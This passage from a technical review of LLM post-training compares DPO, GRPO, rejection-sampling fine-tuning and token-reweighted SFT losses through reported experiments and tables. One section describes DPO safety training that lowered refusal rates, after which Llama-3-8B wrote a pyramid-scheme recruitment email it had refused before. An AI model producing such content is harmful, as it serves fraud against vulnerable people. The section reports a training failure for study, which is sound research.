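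Razin and colleagues found this pattern when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. At worst, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose by about 0.40 in the first five steps. The reversal was temporary, and by step 25 the biggest gains had gone to other forms of "no", such as the lower-case word. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other forms of "yes" took its place.

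For longer responses, they derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let H+ and H− be the sums of the hidden vectors over all positions in the preferred and rejected responses. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

The score has the same form as the gradient formula above, but with the sign reversed and hidden vectors in place of gradients. To test it, researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher a group's score, the further the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups that probability rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response in a pair into the other did not predict the falls. Pairs with high scores also tended to have longer rejected responses.

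### Training to refuse that made models comply

The most serious example involves safety training. Razin and colleagues had two models write two responses to each of several hundred unsafe requests, then trained the models using DPO with refusals as the preferred responses. The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals and training favoured one over the other. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After training, Llama wrote an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, a request it had refused both times before training.

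The rejected responses here came from the models themselves, so on-policy data does not prevent displacement when the two responses are too alike. Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. They added an SFT term to the loss, kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length), or replaced the pairs with refusals and harmful answers that people had labelled. The middle columns give the change in the log-likelihood of the preferred responses:

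| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Falls sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Does not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rises most of the first three |
| DPO on the labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Does not fall |

Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did, even though the preferred refusals still became much less likely. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals, so a fall in the probability of one correct text is as poor a guide to a model's behaviour as a rise in the probability of one wrong text. The filtered set contained fewer than 20 pairs, so part of filtering's advantage over ordinary DPO may come from training less.

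Throwing away most of the data loses useful examples, and near misses are often the most informative. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) keeps difficult pairs and introduces them through a curriculum. It reports better results on chat data than DPO with a likelihood term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) handles ambiguous pairs by searching for small parameter changes that raise the preferred response and lower the rejected one, instead of using a fixed DPO-style loss.

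### Correct steps inside wrong solutions

Reinforcement learning for mathematics has the same problem. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem. Training pushes the correct ones up and the wrong ones down, with weights that depend on the share p of correct solutions in the group:

$$w^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad w^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

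If six of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Every token in a solution gets the same weight, so training penalizes the correct steps in a wrong solution as much as the mistakes.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how penalizing wrong solutions affects correct ones. For each problem, they started from the same model, made a single GRPO update, and checked how the log-likelihoods of the correct solutions had changed. Many barely rose and some fell. When they ignored the wrong solutions, the gains were much larger in two of the three models they tested. In the third, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the penalties held back correct solutions to some problems but helped with others.

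The smallest gains came on problems where the wrong solutions were nearly right or gave the right answer in the wrong format. One problem is to count the odd primes below 30. The wrong solution lists the primes correctly, but leaves 29 out of its list of odd numbers and gives 8 instead of 9. The penalised tokens that most held back the correct solution included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

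In theory, exact on-policy training should avoid this, because penalising wrong samples then makes correct ones more likely on average. Chance variation in groups of eight samples could explain mixed results like those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but not a consistent drop in the probability of correct answers. A sampling temperature below 1 might explain such a drop, because the wrong samples would be full of likely tokens, and penalising those tokens would also make them less likely in correct samples.

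Deng and colleagues kept the wrong solutions but softened the penalty on the tokens that do the most harm. Their method, NTHR, scores each token in a wrong solution by how similar its hidden vector and prediction error are to those in the correct solutions. Tokens above a threshold then get a smaller penalty, or none. The method leaves correct solutions alone because, as Ren explains, their tokens also exert a useful pull-up force that reinforces those solutions. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

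| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |

The gains are consistent but less reliable than they look. For the 3B model, almost all the improvement came from AIME24 and AMC, the two smallest tests, while accuracy fell on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% when training ignored wrong solutions altogether, slightly below ordinary GRPO, even though ignoring them often made correct solutions more likely.

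The problem can cause training to collapse in models that use search engines. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions by searching for documents. The likelihood of correct responses first stagnated and then declined while rewards were still rising. After about 120 steps it dropped sharply, and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of wrong attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt, so training was penalising good searches for mistakes made later in the attempt.

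The squeezing effect concentrates a model's predictions, but in this collapse the predictions became more spread out, and eventually the models produced random tokens. The softmax formula allows for both outcomes. Penalising an unlikely token raises the probability of the most likely one. Penalising the most likely token spreads its probability among the others, and a good opening search is likely to consist of such tokens.

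The proposed remedy adds a penalty only when a response has become less likely, and applies it only to the tokens responsible. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it raised average scores on seven question-answering tests by a relative 45% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary GRPO tends to collapse on this task, so much of that gain probably comes from keeping training stable for longer.

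## Can training on correct answers alone be made good enough?

Training only on correct answers avoids the damage that penalties can do, and it is the only option when a dataset contains only good examples. Developers can improve it by repeatedly replacing the training data with fresh samples from the model, or by changing how much each token counts in the loss. RFT has come close to GRPO when the samples were refreshed often, but has fallen well behind when they were old. Reweighting tokens has raised scores considerably on familiar material such as mathematics, although some versions also make a model's answers less varied.

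### Resampling without penalties

For each problem, GRPO makes the correct solutions in a group more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all the solutions are right or all are wrong, the group has no effect.

RFT can use the same samples and checker but ignores the failures. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes RFT as reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a correct solution and zero for a wrong one. In repeated RFT, the updated model writes the next batch of solutions, so the data shifts towards problems the model can now solve. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 5% of the time and writes four solutions per round. It has a 19% chance of producing at least one correct solution to train on. If its success rate rises to 25%, that chance becomes 68%.

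Fresh samples also matter for problems the model already solves. If all its solutions are correct, the pushes from fresh samples cancel out on average, because the probabilities must sum to one. Pushes from old samples don't cancel, so training on a fixed set keeps pulling the model back towards its earlier wording.

Like the two halves of reinforcement learning that Zhu and colleagues tested separately, GRPO and RFT move the model in the same average direction on a given problem if the samples are fresh and the steps small. Let p be the model's success rate and g the average push from its correct solutions, counting wrong ones as zero. With large groups, GRPO's weights give

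$$\text{RFT: } g, \qquad \text{GRPO: } \frac{g}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

GRPO multiplies the push by 2 for a problem the model solves half the time, and by 3.3 for one it solves 10% or 90% of the time. So penalising failures doesn't change GRPO's aim on any one problem. Its better results must come from how it weights problems against each other, how it behaves with small groups, or other details of training.

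### How close repeated RFT comes

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared these methods on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each round, the current model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests:

| Training | Uses wrong solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
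|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Repeated RFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Repeated RFT with clipping | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Plain RFT trailed GRPO by 4.0 and 2.5 points. An improved version, which nearly matched GRPO, adds two features from PPO. The model is updated several times on each batch, so its samples gradually become out of date. The improved version therefore weights each token by how much its probability has changed since the model wrote it. It also uses clipping, which stops training from raising a token's probability further once it has risen by a set amount. Weighting without clipping did worse than plain RFT. GRPO has both features too, so comparing it with the improved version is a fairer test of what training on wrong solutions adds. In these runs, wrong solutions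 added less than one point, which could be chance.

RFT with clipping improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed down after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of the RFT model's predictions fell much faster than that of the GRPO model's. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so the faster drop means the RFT model was settling on a narrower range of solutions. Xiong and colleagues conclude that negative examples help mainly by keeping the model exploring.

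Their follow-up suggests that a developer can get some of this benefit without negative examples. When they raised the clipping limit to let tokens in correct solutions gain more probability, the Llama model's entropy stayed higher and its later training improved. An unlikely but useful token reaches the usual limit after only a small absolute gain, so a higher limit particularly helps rare lines of reasoning.

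Using wrong solutions badly can also be worse than ignoring them. Reinforce, which gives each correct solution a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of −1, did worse than the improved RFT on both models. Most of the harm came from problems where all four solutions were wrong, because training then penalises those solutions without any example of what should replace them. When Xiong and colleagues removed these problems, Reinforce improved markedly, whereas removing the problems with only correct solutions helped little. GRPO and RFT skip the all-wrong problems automatically.

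### A wider gap with older samples

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, found a much larger difference. The task was to process a range of whole numbers step by step, for example by keeping the multiples of 7, tripling them and then computing a final result. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of at most 100 problems, using the same checker for both methods. The curated set contained only problems that the model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. The accuracies below are averages over three training runs, on 300 new problems of which the untrained model solved 67.3%:

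| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |
| Curated, three rounds of RFT | 70.1% | 77.8% | 7.7 |

Poor tuning of RFT probably doesn't explain GRPO's lead, since Chaudhry tried nine RFT configurations on each set of problems and only one GRPO configuration. Answer length doesn't explain it either. GRPO's solutions hit the length limit more often, and cut-off answers counted as failures. Even if every cut-off RFT answer counted as right and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong, GRPO would still lead by at least 6 points.

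In the first three rows, RFT used solutions that the model had written before training began. In the last row, it sampled new solutions after each of its first two rounds, which recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. That gain is uncertain because the same model's score changed by up to 2.3 points when Chaudhry tested it on a different machine. The three-round version also trained on more solutions and made more updates.

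The remaining 7.7-point gap can't be attributed to negative examples alone, because GRPO and RFT differed in other ways. GRPO took new samples at each of its 300 steps, used a higher learning rate and, on the curated problems, drew 19,200 samples against RFT's 14,016. Chaudhry did not isolate the effect of wrong solutions, which would require RFT to sample at every step too, with the same learning rate and number of samples as GRPO.

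The balance of easy and hard problems may also matter. RFT kept every correct solution, so easy problems dominated its data. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training solutions. GRPO draws the same number of solutions for each problem it selects, and most of its improvement came on hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the untrained model scored 29%. After training on the mixed set, GRPO reached 58%, while no single-round RFT model exceeded 30%. Capping the number of solutions per problem might therefore improve RFT without using wrong solutions.

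When the model sampled its answers instead of always choosing the most likely token, RFT raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But a control run that rewarded the model for stating any final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%. Much of what the model learned from its correct solutions may have been to finish by stating an answer.

Chaudhry's results do not contradict those of Xiong and colleagues, who resampled every round and had thousands of times as many problems. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the number of problems is not the whole explanation. Its RFT run used 100,000 mathematics problems but sampled solutions only once, four per problem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then averaged 24.0% on five tests, compared with 32.0% after GRPO. Across these studies, RFT comes close to GRPO only when solutions are resampled during training, but the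 studies differ in too many other ways to show that resampling is the cause. Chaudhry's evidence also comes from one artificial task and one small model.

### Weighting tokens by their probability

Wu and colleagues ran that comparison to test a change to the SFT loss, which they call dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). It multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model currently gives the token:

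$$\text{loss} = -[p_t]\,\log p_t$$

The square brackets mean that training treats the weight as a fixed number. The change to the logits is then

$$\Delta z_t = s\,p_t(1-p_t), \qquad \Delta z_i = -s\,p_t\,p_i$$

This is the SFT update multiplied by p_t. SFT pushes hardest on tokens that the model finds surprising, while DFT pushes hardest on those it is undecided about:

| Loss | Target at 0.01 | Target at 0.50 | Target at 0.90 |
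|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| DFT | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| SFT, skipping tokens below 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Their argument for DFT's weight starts by rewriting SFT as a form of reinforcement learning in which the inverse of each response's probability appears as a factor. They say this factor makes the gradient excessively large for unlikely responses. However, *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that the ordinary SFT gradient on the logits is bounded. At a single token, the upward push is 1 − p_t, which never exceeds one. The gains from DFT therefore need another explanation.

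After training on 100,000 worked solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.6% with DFT, well above its 18.0% with SFT. When Wu and colleagues used DFT to train the model on its own correct solutions, it reached 35.4%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Log Likelihood* that such losses work only where the model already predicts the training text well. On mathematics, the models they checked gave the training tokens an average probability of about 0.8. A loss with the same gradient as DFT raised the small Qwen model's average score from 17.0% to 32.8%. Ordinary SFT that skipped every token with a probability below 0.2 did almost as well, at 32.0%, so most of the benefit came from ignoring low-probability tokens.

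In medicine, where the average probability was about 0.5, SFT and the DFT-like loss performed about equally. On unfamiliar text puzzles, where it was about 0.01, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2% exactly after SFT and none after training with the DFT-like loss. As the table of pushes shows, at a probability of 0.01 the weight makes the push a hundred times weaker, so the model hardly learns. Wu and colleagues saw a milder form of this with factual questions, where SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

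### Better scores from narrower predictions

DFT's weights depend on the model that is being trained, so each gain in a token's probability increases its weight in later steps. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, worked out where this leads. If training fully fits the weighted data before each update of the weights, then after k updates

$$p_k(v) \propto p_0(v)\,f(v)^k$$

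where p_0 is the starting probability of token v and f is how often v comes next in the training data. Suppose that 60% of the correct solutions to the clips problem continue "48 / 2" and 40% continue "48 × 0.5", and that the model starts out evenly split. SFT would teach it the 60–40 split. Under DFT, the share of "/" rises to 88% after five updates and 98% after ten, although both continuations are correct. Real training is more gradual, but Hu and colleagues also observed DFT rapidly making a model more certain of its likeliest tokens.

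A narrower distribution can raise a test score without improving the model's reasoning much. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves plenty of room for unlikely tokens. Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and discarded the least likely tokens at each position. Both averaged over the same five tests:

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Wu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
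|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.3% | 33.7% |
| SFT | 23.6% | 33.9% |
| DFT | 37.2% | 35.9% |

The untrained model gained 12 points from the change in test conditions alone, and DFT's lead over SFT shrank from 13.5 points to 2. We would expect this if DFT has much the same effect as a lower temperature. The comparison is imperfect because Hu and colleagues trained on a tenth as many examples and may have worded their prompts differently. On Qwen3-8B-Base, they found that DFT beat SFT by almost 6 points but did not improve on the untrained model.

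The cost appears when a model gets several attempts. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 solutions and let it try each problem 16 times:

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 64.1% |
| SFT | 23.5% | 55.5% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% |
| DFT with an anchor | 35.9% | 60.9% |
| Weights from the starting model | 39.7% | 68.6% |

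The anchor is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. It comes from *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which reports that DFT drifts from that model and becomes unstable. In this test, the anchor restored much of the variety but left the average unchanged.

Wang and colleagues instead compute each token's weight from a frozen copy of the starting model, so the weight doesn't rise as the token becomes more likely during training. With the same weighting rule as DFT, this change alone added almost 15 points to the share of problems the model solved at least once. On programming tests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 51.8% before training, 43.9% after SFT, 42.2% after DFT and 55.3% after training with token weights from the frozen copy.

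Frozen weights still neglect a correct token to which the starting model gave a low probability, and the token at the fork is often one of these. Hu and colleagues therefore give the frozen copy the right answer before it assigns the weights. With the answer 72 in its input, it should give "/" a higher probability after "In May she sold 48", so that token gets more weight. The model in training is not given this hint. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method averaged 42.7%, compared with 38.7% for ordinary frozen weights. On Qwen3-8B-Base it did slightly worse, at 47.8% against 48.6%, although a variant that trained only on the better-supported tokens in each solution reached 49.7%.

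### What reweighting might do to wrong answers

Lin and Han found that DFT can also do worse than SFT on mathematics. After training on their corrected versions of Qwen3-8B's own mistakes, average accuracy was 48.8% with DFT and 50.5% with SFT. This may be because the model assigns the lowest probability to the corrected tokens, in which case DFT gives the least weight to the corrections it is meant to teach.

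None of these studies of reweighted losses appears to have tracked the likelihood of wrong responses. Wu and colleagues measured token probabilities on the training solutions, and Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues measured entropy and distance from the starting model. Lin and Han trained on pairs and followed the wrong solutions under SFT and Reward-SFT, but they do not discuss what happened to those solutions under DFT.

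We can partly predict the result of such a test from the update formula. DFT multiplies every logit change at a position by the same number, so for a small step it changes how fast wrong tokens gain probability but not which ones gain it. In the model that nearly always doubles, DFT nearly stops this form of pull-up by shrinking the whole update so much that the model also learns very little. One SFT step with s = 1 almost doubled the probability of the wrong token "−" and made the correct token "/" more than five times as likely. One DFT step raises the probability of "−" by less than 1% and that of "/" by less than 2%.

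DFT could worsen the pull-up effect when correct and wrong solutions share a prefix. Suppose each prefix token has a probability of 0.9 and the correct token at the fork has a probability of 0.1. SFT pushes nine times as hard on the fork token as on each prefix token, while DFT pushes equally hard on both, with a strength of 0.09. A larger share of DFT's push therefore goes to the text that the solutions have in common. A near miss could then gain more for a given improvement at the fork. This prediction covers only the direct pushes, and nobody seems to have tested it.

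### Choosing a method

A developer who has only demonstrations and no way to check new answers should choose the loss based on how well the model already predicts the demonstrations. Plain SFT is the safer choice for new facts or an unfamiliar kind of task. For familiar material, such as mathematics for a model already trained on a lot of it, weighting the loss with a frozen model has given the best results so far. DFT is simpler and may suit a system that gives one answer per question, but the developer should first check whether a lower sampling temperature would bring the same gain.

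Strong results at this stage can mislead a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning afterwards. In tests by Wang and colleagues on Qwen3-8B-Base, DFT started 13 points ahead of SFT but finished 3 points behind after the same reinforcement learning, at 39.6% against 42.7%. The model trained with weights from the frozen copy reached 46.2%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, saw similar reversals on logic puzzles. On one small Qwen model, SFT that skipped unlikely tokens scored best before reinforcement learning and worst after it. Zhang and Xu's team proposes giving more weight to a token when the model itself might plausibly write what follows it in the training solution, so that SFT concentrates on text the model will revisit during reinforcement learning.

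Repeated RFT with clipping is a reasonable starting point when there is a reliable checker and enough compute for sampling. It is simpler than GRPO, the model learns quickly at first, and it never penalises a good step in a failed solution. It needs frequent resampling and probably a limit on how many solutions are used from each easy problem. GRPO becomes more attractive when training is long, when hard problems matter most, or when the RFT model's solutions start to look alike.

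Negative examples are most useful when the model keeps making a particular mistake even after training on more correct examples. A developer can limit them to one stage of training. Lin and Han, for example, trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of corrected and wrong solutions before running GRPO. The model scored 41.3% on AIME24 and 86.0% on AMC23, compared with 36.3% and 77.5% after GRPO alone.
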